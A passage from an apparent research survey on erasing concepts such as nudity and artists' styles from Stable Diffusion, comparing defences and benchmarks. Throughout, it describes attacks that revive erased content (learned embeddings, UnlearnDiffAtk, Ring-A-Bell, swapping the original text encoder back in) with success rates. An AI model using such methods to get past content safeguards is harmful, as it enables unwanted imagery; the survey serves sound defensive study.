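Further evidence for this reading is that embeddings the search had learned on models edited to remove Van Gogh's style also produced his style in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pham and colleagues at first took this to mean that the methods had moved the concept to a new place in the embedding space. In the final version of their paper, they offer the simpler explanation that these embeddings already worked before the edit, which missed them. The result fits this explanation well, though the evidence again consists of sample pictures.

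Later researchers reached much the same conclusion with other tests. Weng and colleagues write that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and image without fully erasing the concept, and Xiang and colleagues describe them as severing "text-image links". But an edit could weaken a concept as well as block its name, which would fit the lower recovery rates of Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia.

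### A harder test for erasure

The attack needs the model's weights, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its practical use, but the claim of permanence explicitly covered users who have the weights.

Searches over ordinary text soon recovered erased concepts too. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that one such search brought back churches in 60 percent of attempts on an ESD model.

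Testing a method only on the concept's name and a few paraphrases was therefore no longer enough. Pham and colleagues urged other researchers to include their search in evaluations, and new methods now had to demonstrate robustness as well as thorough erasure and few side effects. By 2024, researchers were reporting attack success rates alongside FID and CLIP scores. Weng and colleagues later made learned embeddings a standard part of their benchmark.

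As a remedy, Pham and colleagues suggested searching during erasure for inputs that revive the concept and training the model against them. They warned that this training must preserve the model's other abilities, because the models that best resisted their search often drew everything else badly.

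## 2024: erasure trained against attacks, and what it costs

In November 2023, a team in Taiwan published an erasure method that used adversarial training, as Pham and colleagues had suggested, and at least four more such methods followed in 2024. Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers train a classifier on pictures altered to fool it. In erasure, it makes attacks fail more often, but searching for attacks takes computing time and the extra erasing can damage other concepts.

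### A search inside the training loop

Yimeng Zhang and colleagues studied the idea in detail in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which introduced a method called AdvUnlearn. They write it as one problem inside another:

minimise L_erase(θ, c′) over the weights θ,

where c′ is the input near the concept's name c that minimises L_attack(θ, c′) = ‖ε(z_t, c′) − ε\*(z_t, c)‖².

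In the inner problem, an attacker looks for an input that makes the edited model (ε) predict the noise that the original model (ε\*) predicts for the concept's name. In the outer problem, the defender trains the edited model on that input with an erasure loss, which in AdvUnlearn is ESD's. Training alternates between the two because blocking one input may leave others that work.

In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted (0.6, 0.4) for "Van Gogh", and training moved this to (−0.2, 0.6). The attack loss for the name alone is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose adding an extra embedding before the name brings the prediction back to (0.55, 0.42). This lowers the attack loss to about 0.003, so the inner search selects that embedding, and the outer step trains the model to predict something like (−0.2, 0.6) for this input too.

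AdvUnlearn's search puts a random embedding in front of the concept's name and improves it in 30 gradient steps. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the name with the learned embedding, or adding the two together, but the resulting models were about twice as easy to attack.

They tested the edited models with a different search, UnlearnDiffAtk. It takes prompts from I2P, puts five extra tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of each, and adjusts those tokens until the model draws nudity. Finding the tokens requires the model's weights, but the result is ordinary text that anyone could type.

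### AdvUnlearn stage by stage

The team built the method up in stages and measured each one on nudity, with FID computed from 10,000 pictures for COCO captions:

| Version | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with a retain set | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
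| The same with a retain set | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD alone | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Adversarial training by itself lowered the attack success rate by 30 points, but FID rose by more than 8 and pictures for harmless prompts became visibly worse. ESD has no loss that protects other prompts. With adversarial training, it also has to suppress a new input at every iteration, and each of these many extra updates can degrade images for other prompts.

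The retain set was meant to prevent this. It contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", with object names from a standard image collection. A language model first removed any that might lead to nudity. At each iteration, training takes five of these prompts and adds a penalty,

γ ‖ε(z_t, c̃) − ε\*(z_t, c̃)‖²,

where c̃ is a retained prompt and γ sets the weight of the penalty. This repaired most of the damage to FID, but the attack success rate climbed back to 64.79 percent. The defence had lost about 21 of the 30 points it had gained.

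Yimeng Zhang and colleagues then trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, and the attack success rate fell to 21.13 percent with a slightly better FID. A text attack can reach the denoiser only through the encoder, so if the encoder turns every variant of "nudity" into harmless vectors, the denoiser receives nothing that leads to nudity, even though its weights are unchanged.

ESD alone probably did so much better against attacks when applied to the encoder, where only 3.52 percent succeeded, because training distorted the encoder for all text. An attacker can't prompt for nudity if the encoder no longer conveys what prompts mean. Nothing in ESD's loss prevents this distortion, and because every prompt passes through the encoder, it ruins harmless pictures as well, which explains the FID of 59.10. Two other erasure methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, had the same problem, but worse.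 Attacks succeeded only 7 and 2 percent of the time, but FID was 129 and 233, and the models produced similar pictures whatever the prompt.

Even with a retain set, the compromise depends heavily on the settings. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the attack success rate from 13 to 37 percent. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues settled on 0.3 for nudity. The choice of retained prompts mattered even more. With object names from COCO, attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time if the language model had filtered the list and 38 percent if it hadn't. With names from ImageNet, the figures were 45 and 51 percent. FID barely reflected these differences, staying between 18.85 and 19.34 in all four cases. An unfiltered list can include prompts that sometimes lead to nudity, and retaining those prompts works against the erasure.

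FID also understates the side effects of the final version, whose pictures matched their prompts less well than those from ordinary ESD. The final version had a CLIP score of 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the original model.

Styles and objects were easier:

| Erased concept | ESD: attack success | ESD: FID | AdvUnlearn: attack success | AdvUnlearn: FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
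| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 18.71 | 2% | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 20.95 | 6% | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 21.40 | 14% | 17.78 |
| Tench | 48% | 18.12 | 4% | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 24.81 | 8% | 17.92 |

AdvUnlearn was better than ESD on both measures for all five concepts. For styles and objects, training only the encoder's first layer was enough, whereas nudity needed many more layers. However, these tests all used text, and Pham and colleagues' search for embeddings still succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 24 to 48 percent of attempts, depending on the concept.

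A developer can also move the edited encoder to other models with the same kind of encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edited encoder cut the attack success rate for nudity from 96 to 16 percent without further training. In DreamShaper, a community model that differs more from the original, the rate fell only from 90 to 61 percent. The ease of swapping encoders is a serious weakness for open weights, because the denoiser is unchanged and OpenAI's original encoder is public. Anyone who downloads the model can put the original encoder back and undo the erasure.

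### The price in computing time

AdvUnlearn runs for 1,000 iterations at 78.57 seconds each on an A6000 graphics processor, which takes about 22 hours for one concept. Moon and colleagues measured 106 minutes for ESD on the same type of processor, so adversarial training made erasure roughly twelve times slower.

Most of this time goes into the search. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues also tested a fast variant that replaces the 30 gradient steps with one. It moves every number in the learned embedding by the same fixed amount, up or down, whichever reduces the attack loss:

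δ = δ₀ − α sign(∇L_attack),

where δ₀ is the random starting embedding and α the size of the step. An iteration then takes 12.13 seconds, and the whole run about 3.4 hours. The 29 steps saved account for 66 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds each. At that rate, the full search takes up nearly nine tenths of every iteration.

The fast variant raises the attack success rate from 21.13 to 28.87 percent and FID from 19.34 to 19.92. Saving more than 18 hours seems worth the loss of about eight points of robustness for many purposes, though perhaps not for the content that companies most want to remove. The fast variant still takes twice as long as ESD, partly because it also processes the retained prompts.

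### Cheaper searches

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, saved time in another part of the search by optimising the embedding at a single stage of denoising. Textual inversion looks for an embedding that works at all stages, from pure noise to finished picture, but they found that a single stage was often enough to make the model generate a concept that ESD had erased.

The RACE method starts from a model already edited with ESD. At each iteration, it generates a picture denoised up to a randomly chosen stage. It then takes ten gradient steps to find a change δ to the name's embedding c that revives the concept, with no number in the embedding changing by more than 0.1. It trains the denoiser to produce the ESD target for c when given c + δ. This is meant to erase the concept for embeddings close to c as well as for c itself.

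RACE has no retain set, and its results resemble those of AdvUnlearn's second stage, before the retain set is added. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 80 percent with ESD to 47 percent with RACE, while FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16. After parachutes were erased, a classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes was 41 percent with RACE, compared with 57 percent with ESD. RACE did better on Van Gogh's style, where attack success fell from 36 to 4 percent and FID rose by only 1.5. For styles, RACE, like ESD, trains only the cross-attention layers, which may be why it did less damage there.

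Kim and colleagues tried two ways to improve the compromise between image quality and robustness, but in both the loss outweighed the gain. Penalising changes to the weights lowered FID from 25.16 to 24.42 but let UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rise to 62 percent. Then they erased the related words "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" as well, which raised FID to 30.97 and barely helped against UnlearnDiffAtk, which still succeeded 46 percent of the time.

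The method worked poorly on broad concepts. Attack success fell from 79 to 68 percent for violence and only from 85 to 80 percent for illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the keywords don't describe the offending pictures well. They used CLIP scores to measure how closely the original model's pictures matched each keyword, and "nudity" scored much higher than "violence" or "illegal act". The neighbourhood around a word that describes the pictures poorly may contain little of what the developer wants to remove.

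Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoided gradient steps entirely. Their method, RECE, first erases the concept with UCE's formula for editing the key and value matrices. It then calculates the embedding c′ that comes closest to restoring the old keys and values:

c′ = (λI + Σ WᵢᵀWᵢ)⁻¹ (Σ WᵢᵀWᵢ,old) c.

Here Wᵢ are the edited key and value matrices, Wᵢ,old are the originals, and λ sets the penalty on long vectors. RECE erases c′ with the same editing formula, calculates a new reviving embedding for the new matrices, and repeats.

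In the two-number example for UCE, the edited matrix had the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), and the input (−1/3, 4/3) still produced the erased output (1, 0). RECE's formula gives exactly this input when λ = 0. With λ = 0.1 it gives (−0.26, 1.12), which produces (0.84, 0.03), still most of the old output. The λ penalty shortens the vector and is meant to protect other concepts. Erasing a zero vector would leave the matrices unchanged, so Gong and colleagues expect shorter vectors to cause less disruption. Without the penalty, the model had trouble drawing unrelated things.

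To decide when to stop erasing nudity, they generated an image from each reviving embedding. The first three embeddings still produced nudity and the next two didn't, so they ran three rounds. The edit took 3.4 seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3,720 seconds for ESD.

On ordinary I2P prompts, RECE reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 66, while UCE left 186 and ESD-u left 121. RECE's side effects were modest. Gong and colleagues measured FID against the original model's pictures, so an unchanged model would score zero. RECE scored 2.82, UCE 1.82 and ESD-u 3.73.

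Ring-A-Bell, which builds prompts without access to the edited model, succeeded against RECE only 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent against UCE and 70 percent against ESD-u. UnlearnDiffAtk, however, succeeded against RECE 65 percent of the time, almost as often as against ESD-u (66 percent). RECE's formula looks for one embedding that restores the old keys and values in every layer. An attacker needs only an image that contains nudity, and can probably get one from inputs that restore those keys and values poorly. No embedding of the kind RECE looks for remained after the third round, but this is weak evidence that other inputs will fail.

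The search also depends on what the model associates with the concept. When Gong and colleagues used the original model to generate 60 images from the word "nudity", NudeNet detected 89 exposed female body parts and one male. RECE reduced detections of female nudity on I2P from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10.

### Limiting the damage

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights and adds a small trained network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Each eraser adds a correction to its layer's output, and together the erasers amount to 0.37 percent of the denoiser's size. Training alternates between teaching the erasers ESD's target and optimizing a prompt to bring the concept back.

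Receler limits side effects by restricting where in the picture an eraser can act. It averages the attention maps for the concept's name and marks every location above a threshold as part of the concept. If M is 1 in those locations and 0 elsewhere, and o is an eraser's output, the extra loss is

‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²,

averaged over the layers, where ⊙ means multiplication location by location. A correction inside the marked area costs nothing, and any correction outside it counts against the eraser. With a car in a street, for instance, the method should change the car and leave the street alone.

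Huang and colleagues tested each component on the ten CIFAR-10 objects, using paraphrases such as "stealth bomber" for an airplane:

| Version | Erased object still detected | Other objects detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| All three | 17.6% | 82.1% |

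Adversarial prompts alone made the erasers more robust but slightly more harmful to other objects. Combining them with the mask improved both results, so robustness and precision don't always conflict. The average hides some failures, such as cars still appearing in 62 percent of the pictures for paraphrased prompts.

For nudity, P4D, a search guided by the original model, succeeded 31 percent of the time against Receler and 54 percent against ESD. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 1 percent of the time against Receler and 56 percent against ESD, although with prompts for violence it still reached 59 percent against Receler. Receler's FID was 14.10, close to the original model's 14.27. These results are excellent for a service that keeps its weights private, but a user who downloads the model can leave out the erasers, as with Lyu and colleagues' SPMs.

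*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025; first version August 2024) separates the search for attacks from the final erasure. The first stage, "search thoroughly enough", uses adversarial training only to find inputs that revive the concept. The second, "robustly erase once", removes the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with anchor concepts in the loss to limit the harm to everything else. In the other methods, damage from hundreds of small erasures can build up in the released model, and STEREO's design should avoid some of it.

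According to *SuMa* (2025), a later erasure method that used STEREO as a baseline, STEREO withstands the embedding-search attack that still defeats AdvUnlearn and RACE, but it reduces image quality. *VisualErase* reports that STEREO took 30 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style on an H100, a much faster processor than those used for AdvUnlearn and RECE.

### Where the attacks land

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared these methods for nudity and added their own, S-GRACE. FID here comes from 30,000 pictures, which is probably why AdvUnlearn and RACE score lower than in their own papers, which used 10,000 and 5,000:

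| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | P4D succeeds | Ring-A-Bell succeeds | FID | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.05 | – |
| ESD | 80.0% | 75.0% | 26.1% | 14.36 | – |
| RECE | 65.5% | 64.8% | 13.4% | 14.45 | under 1 |
| RACE | 47.0% | 49.0% | 19.7% | 16.05 | 72 |
| Receler | 42.3% | 31.2% | 1.1% | 14.10 | 90 |
| STEREO | 31.0% | 29.6% | 7.8% | 15.70 | 40 |
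| AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 15.04 | 1,170 |
| S-GRACE | 12.7% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 15.01 | 4 |

Some of the attack figures come from the original papers and Yin and colleagues measured the rest, so small differences mean little. For example, Ring-A-Bell's success rate against ESD is 26 percent here but was 56 and 70 percent in the Receler and RECE papers. Among the 2023 and 2024 methods, those that took more computing time tended to resist UnlearnDiffAtk better, though STEREO resisted it better than RACE and Receler did and took less time. AdvUnlearn's time of 1,170 minutes (19.5 hours) is close to the 22 hours its own paper implies.

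Yin and colleagues argue that earlier methods train against poorly placed attack samples. A concept such as "nudity" covers a region of the text encoder's output that includes many related expressions. A few attack samples can miss parts of that region, and adding more doesn't help much if they fall outside it. Erasing the samples that fall outside also harms other concepts there.

To test this, they wrote 200 prompts for each concept, ran them through the encoder and found the centre of the results. They then measured the distance from that centre to the centre of each method's attack samples. For nudity, the distance was 188 for RACE's 800 samples, 108 for AdvUnlearn's 1,000 and 23 for S-GRACE's 32. Attack success was also highest for RACE and lowest for S-GRACE.

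The pattern is much weaker for other concepts. With Van Gogh's style, Receler's samples were further from the centre than any other method's, yet no attack succeeded against it. With illegal activity, AdvUnlearn's samples were half as far from the centre as RACE's, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both. The comparison also favours S-GRACE, because S-GRACE's search pulls samples towards the concept's position in the encoder. The methods also differ in other ways, including which part of the model they train, so the distances can't show why one is more robust than another.

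S-GRACE begins its search with words that a language model associates with the concept, 50 of them for nudity. It joins a random selection into a starting input and adjusts it to reduce the sum of two errors,

‖n − ε(z_t, c′)‖² + ‖T(c′) − T\*(p)‖²,

where n is the noise added to a picture of the concept, p the concept's name, T the encoder being edited and T\* the original. The first term makes the input revive the concept in the picture, and the second keeps its meaning close to the concept's name.

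The erasure involves only the text encoder. Training moves the encoding of c′ away from the old encoding of the concept's name, while penalties keep it near its original value and hold the encodings of unrelated words in place. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty on c′, attacks on nudity never succeeded, but FID rose to 91. Applying ESD alone to the encoder causes the same kind of failure.

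The whole run has 200 training steps and at most 320 attack steps, compared with 30,000 attack steps for AdvUnlearn. The training steps also take little compute because they don't run the denoiser. Much of the speed of the four-minute run therefore comes from this simpler training, as well as from better-placed samples.

Removing the pull towards the concept's name raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against nudity erasure from 13 to 74 percent. Replacing the language model's words with random starting inputs raised the rate for nudity only from 13 to 14 percent, but it let 66 percent of attacks succeed for Van Gogh's style.

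Yin and colleagues also varied the number of samples for nudity. With 16, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 45 percent of the time and the CLIP score was 31.26, close to the original model's 31.34. The figures were 13 percent and 29.44 with 32 samples, and 12 percent and 29.21 with 64. So 16 samples were too few, and going beyond 32 added almost no protection. But the step from 16 to 32 also caused most of the loss in CLIP score. S-GRACE's better sampling greatly reduced the compute needed for robust erasure, but it did little to reduce the damage to the rest of the model, since its CLIP score was about the same as AdvUnlearn's (29.44 and 29.30).

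## 2024 to 2025: measuring the damage to other concepts

Most papers from 2023 and 2024 reported side effects as FID and CLIP score on COCO captions, but these scores can hide severe damage to a few concepts. Suppose that 100 of 30,000 captions mention a camera, and that an erasure makes the model draw something else for all 100. If the CLIP score of each picture falls from 31 to 21, the average falls by only 0.03. FID may not change at all, because it is computed without the prompts, so a good photograph of a table counts the same whether the user asked for a table or a camera.

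Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, erased "gun" with several methods and then prompted the models for cameras. The original model drew a recognisable camera 93 percent of the time. This fell to 87 percent with UCE, 68 percent with ESD, and 40 percent with Co-Erasing, which trains on reference pictures of the concept as well as its name. FID on COCO captions did not reflect these differences. UCE and Co-Erasing had almost the same FID, 35.6 and 35.9, and ESD had a better one, 31.8. Co-Erasing damaged phones and umbrellas almost as much as cameras, probably because it learns to avoid shapes and poses that guns share with harmless objects.

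Researchers therefore began to check concepts one by one. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how early evaluations relied on a few direct prompts and coarse quality measures, while newer ones increasingly test closely related concepts, paraphrases and compound descriptions.

### Protecting what suffers most

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, measured the harm to each concept c by generating 200 pictures of it before an erasure and 200 after, and averaging the fall in CLIP score:

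δ(c) = (1/200) Σ [S(original picture i, c) − S(edited picture i, c)].

Erasing "nudity" damaged "naked", "women", "men" and "person" the most, and barely affected "garbage truck" or "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus", and barely affected "women".

Many methods had tried to protect the rest of the model by preserving a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. In both tests, the CLIP scores of these neutral prompts barely fell, so penalizing changes to them does little to protect a concept like "women". Bui and colleagues also compared the pictures generated before and after erasing nudity for the whole vocabulary of the CLIP encoder. Neutral prompts changed by a moderate amount compared with the rest of the vocabulary, while "women" and "men" changed more. Preserving even one related concept ("person" for nudity, "road" for garbage trucks) worked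 better than preserving a neutral one.

It is hard to guess in advance which concepts need protection. Bui and colleagues found that the concepts whose text embeddings lie closest to the target's are not always the most damaged. Of the concepts they compared, the empty prompt was the second closest to "nudity", after "naked", yet its CLIP score fell least. "A photo" and "president" were about equally close to "nudity", but erasing it damaged them to different degrees.

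Their method, adversarial preservation, looks for the most disturbed concept during training. Let c be the concept to erase, ∅ the neutral prompt, ε\* the original model and ε the edited one. Training minimises

‖ε(z_t, c) − ε\*(z_t, ∅)‖² + λ ‖ε(z_t, a) − ε\*(z_t, a)‖²,

where a is the concept that currently makes the second term largest. The first term erases c by giving it the neutral prompt's prediction. The second restores whatever the erasure has disturbed most so far. AdvUnlearn also runs a search inside the training loop, but it looks for inputs that still produce the target, whereas this search looks for innocent concepts that have changed.

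An unrestricted search over embeddings failed because it soon drifted to inputs that produced only a background in the object's colours. Bui and colleagues therefore restricted the search to a list of 3,000 common English words. The program gives each candidate word a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient steps, pushing them towards a single word. To save computing time, it considers only the 100 words whose embeddings are closest to the target's, or 50 for nudity. However, closeness in the text embedding had already proved a poor guide to damage. The 50 candidates for nudity also include "naked" and "sexual", which a user erasing nudity would not want to preserve.

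Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes at once, in four combinations, and ran a classifier on generated pictures of the other five. With their method, the correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 79.9 percent of the pictures, compared with 66.5 percent after Concept Ablation and 49.5 percent after UCE. In the nudity test, a detector found exposed body parts in 1.7 percent of the I2P pictures, down from 10.9 percent before erasure and compared with 2.4 percent for ESD. FID was also better (15.5 against 17.1). The edited model mostly stopped drawing breasts and genitals but still drew bare feet, perhaps because the search had protected concepts related to "person". Training on an A100 processor took less than six hours for nudity and less than one hour for other concepts.

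### A map of the damage

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) then mapped how erasing each concept affects others. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. To find breeds related to the English springer, they generated 500 images of English springers with Stable Diffusion and noted which other breeds were among a classifier's top ten predictions for each image. The Clumber spaniel was in the top ten for 315 images and the border collie for 39.

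The experiment erased one class at a time by redirecting it to an empty prompt, and recorded how much less often the classifier recognised each of the 25 classes. The results form a graph in which every concept is a node, and the link from one concept to another shows how much erasing the first harms the second. Almost all the strong links were between concepts in the same group. For example, erasing the English springer harmed other dogs but left trucks and trombones nearly intact. The links were also asymmetric, so erasing A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A.

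The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells). Every erasure harmed them, even erasing Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model already drew both objects unreliably, which suggests that weakly learned concepts are fragile. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, with the projector in place of the oboe.

This is good evidence that strong damage stays close to the target, with two reservations. Bui and colleagues found weak effects further away when they used more sensitive measures, such as the classifier's confidence. They also used a classifier's confusions both to choose the relatives and to measure the harm, so a slight change in a picture of a Clumber spaniel could switch the classifier's guess to another breed. Counting a picture as correct when the right label is among the classifier's top five guesses reduces this problem but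 may not remove it.

Next, they compared anchors. Redirecting a concept to a synonym harmed other concepts the least but also erased the least. Unrelated anchors did about as much harm as the empty prompt. Broader categories, such as "dog" for the English springer, still harmed related concepts, although Kumari and colleagues had recommended such anchors for Concept Ablation. Closely related concepts worked best as anchors, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer, or a moving van or school bus for the garbage truck.

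Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) finds such an anchor automatically. Its formula resembles that of adversarial preservation, but one concept a serves as both the anchor and the thing to protect:

‖ε(z_t, c) − ε\*(z_t, a)‖² + λ ‖ε(z_t, a) − ε\*(z_t, a)‖².

Training minimises this sum, while the search picks the a that makes it largest. Suppose λ is 1 and the two errors are 0.05 and 0.40 for a synonym of "English springer", 0.30 and 0.35 for "Clumber spaniel", and 0.50 and 0.01 for "golf ball". The sums are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.51, so the search picks the Clumber spaniel. The first error is small for synonyms, and the second is small for concepts that the edit hasn't disturbed. But the search may not always pick a close relative, since the first error can keep growing as concepts become less alike. In some experiments, the search moved from close relatives to less related concepts as training went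 on. The anchor can also be a mixture of a few concepts.

These are the results for erasing five Imagenette classes at once:

| Method | Erased classes still recognised | Other classes: first guess | Other classes: top five guesses | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
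| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% | 72.8% | 16.9 |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% | 79.9% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 1.9% | 73.6% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

Adversarial preservation lost almost 23 points on the other classes while its FID rose by only 0.2, which again shows how poorly FID measures damage to particular concepts.

AGE's lead over adversarial preservation is smaller than it looks, because AGE chose its anchors from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include all the classes in the test. Adversarial preservation chose from only the list of common English words. When AGE used that list in one of the four combinations, its top-five recognition of the other classes fell from 94.4 to 85.4 percent, and it erased less thoroughly. With a list written by ChatGPT, which contained near-synonyms such as "chapel" and "shrine" for "church", AGE preserved the other classes best, at 96.5 percent, but the erased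 classes were still among the classifier's top five guesses for 58 percent of the pictures.

AGE erased nudity about as well as adversarial preservation and had a better FID (14.2 against 15.5). The two methods were also close on artists' styles. MACE distorted the styles of other artists much less than either method but left more of the style it was meant to erase.

Erasing all 25 NetFive concepts at once brought back the trade-off between erasing and preserving. Top-five recognition of 75 other concepts was 91.8 percent with AGE, 72.1 percent with ESD and 0.1 percent with UCE. But the erased concepts were still among the top five guesses for 34 percent of AGE's pictures, compared with 22 percent of ESD's. ESD's damage was also no longer limited to nearby concepts, as recognition of boats, aircraft and similar craft fell from 99 to 64 percent.

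### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark around concepts that contain other concepts. They took 79 everyday objects from COCO, excluding people, and sorted them into 11 categories such as vehicles, animals and food. Each prompt names an object and can specify its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be omitted, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 descriptions per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in total.

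For each target, the erase set contains the target and every more specific version of it, and the preserve set contains everything else. Erasing "car", for example, should also erase "red car" but leave "bus" intact. The tests covered UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, with four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures scored the results, and all four gave similar figures.

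In the benchmark's leading example, a method erased too little in one case and too much in another. After it erased "car", the prompt "red car" still produced a red car. After it erased "red car", the model had trouble with "red bus". This is probably because such edits affect a prompt according to how much it resembles the target. Extra words move a description away from "car", while "red bus" shares a word and a kind of object with "red car". The benchmark's averages fit this explanation. Erasure became less reliable as descriptions moved further from the target, and concepts in the preserve set were harmed most when they were close to it.

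These are CLIP's figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Erase set still drawn | Preserve set still drawn | Vehicles drawn after erasing "vehicle" | Attribute found on the other object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 95.4% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 94.8% | 61.1% |
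| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 94.0% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 93.2% | 60.0% |

The first two columns measure the effect on neighbours. RECE, the most thorough method, still left almost a quarter of the erase set, and UCE, which did the least damage to the preserve set, still lost a quarter of it. Individual neighbours could suffer larger losses. After four of the methods erased "cup", the models drew a cup in 8 to 10 percent of pictures, but their rate for wine glasses fell from 91 percent to between 41 and 47 percent.

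The third column measures evasion through subtypes. Saha and colleagues erased a whole category by its name and then asked for its members, such as "bicycle" or "large pizza". Erasing the word "vehicle" had almost no effect on vehicles. In seven of the eleven categories, members still appeared in at least 81 percent of pictures with every method. Erasure worked best on kitchen and indoor objects, which still appeared in 57 to 66 percent of pictures. A user can get round this kind of erasure with a more specific noun, without an automated search.

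The last column measures attribute leakage, in which a description moves from the erased object to another one. Given a prompt such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", a model from which "bench" has been erased may draw a wooden bird. The original model mixed up attributes in 35 percent of pictures, and the erasures raised that by 17 to 26 percentage points. Size words leaked most often, but the original model already misplaced those more than half the time. Erasure had a larger effect on colours, which the original model misplaced in 20 percent of pictures and the edited models in 46 to 50 percent.

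Attention maps help explain the leakage. Before erasure, "wooden" acts mainly on the bench. Afterwards, its influence moves to the bird, because the word is still in the prompt but the bench it described is missing.

Saha and colleagues also found that erasure reversed the usual pattern in the attention maps for the erased object's name. In an unedited model, attention to a word concentrates on the object if the model draws it and spreads across the picture if it doesn't. When "couch" was successfully erased, attention to the word stayed concentrated in one place, but when the couch survived, attention was scattered over irrelevant areas such as the background. Methods with more scattered attention also tended to have more surviving targets, and RECE had low values for both.

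This is a correlation over a handful of methods, so it doesn't show that scattering attention causes erasure to fail. One possible explanation is that a couch that still appears after erasure no longer depends much on the word "couch". Lu and colleagues had found that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the prompt, so the denoiser might still get enough information from the other words. If so, a method that only turns attention away from a name, as Forget-Me-Not does, could leave the object in the picture.

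Erasing the specific versions of a concept one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. Saha and colleagues erased "teddy bear" together with its 63 compound descriptions. The models still drew teddy bears after a single combined edit, but none of the models did after the descriptions were erased one at a time. This comparison measured only how well the target disappeared, and 63 successive edits could do a lot of harm to other concepts.

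The benchmark has some weaknesses. The paper's limitations section lists fine-tuning methods as excluded, although its main results include ESD and AdvUnlearn. The extra tests on newer versions of Stable Diffusion cover only the other four methods. The damage is also much larger than in *Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which tested five methods on more than 100 concepts and found that UCE reduced recognition of visually similar objects only from 85.0 to 82.7 percent. The difference may arise because the compound descriptions in SEE are more fragile than plain names.

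A picture of a tiger can remain recognisable and still show a leg in the wrong place. Amara and colleagues also scored pictures with a model trained on people's judgements of image flaws, where higher scores mean fewer flaws. After UCE erased "cat", the score for similar animals fell from 88 to 72. Eleven people compared pictures from before and after UCE edits and preferred the originals.

### Where a concept ends

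All these measurements require someone to decide which changes are intended. This is fairly easy for cats. Amara and colleagues want "kitten" and "tabby" to disappear with "cat", while "tiger" and "cheetah" stay. Some choices in other benchmarks are debatable. NetFive counts damage to bell cotes as a side effect of erasing "church", but bell cotes are usually part of a church.

Artistic styles are harder still, because they have no agreed hierarchy and painters borrow from one another. Amara and colleagues erased 15 artists and asked the models for similar ones:

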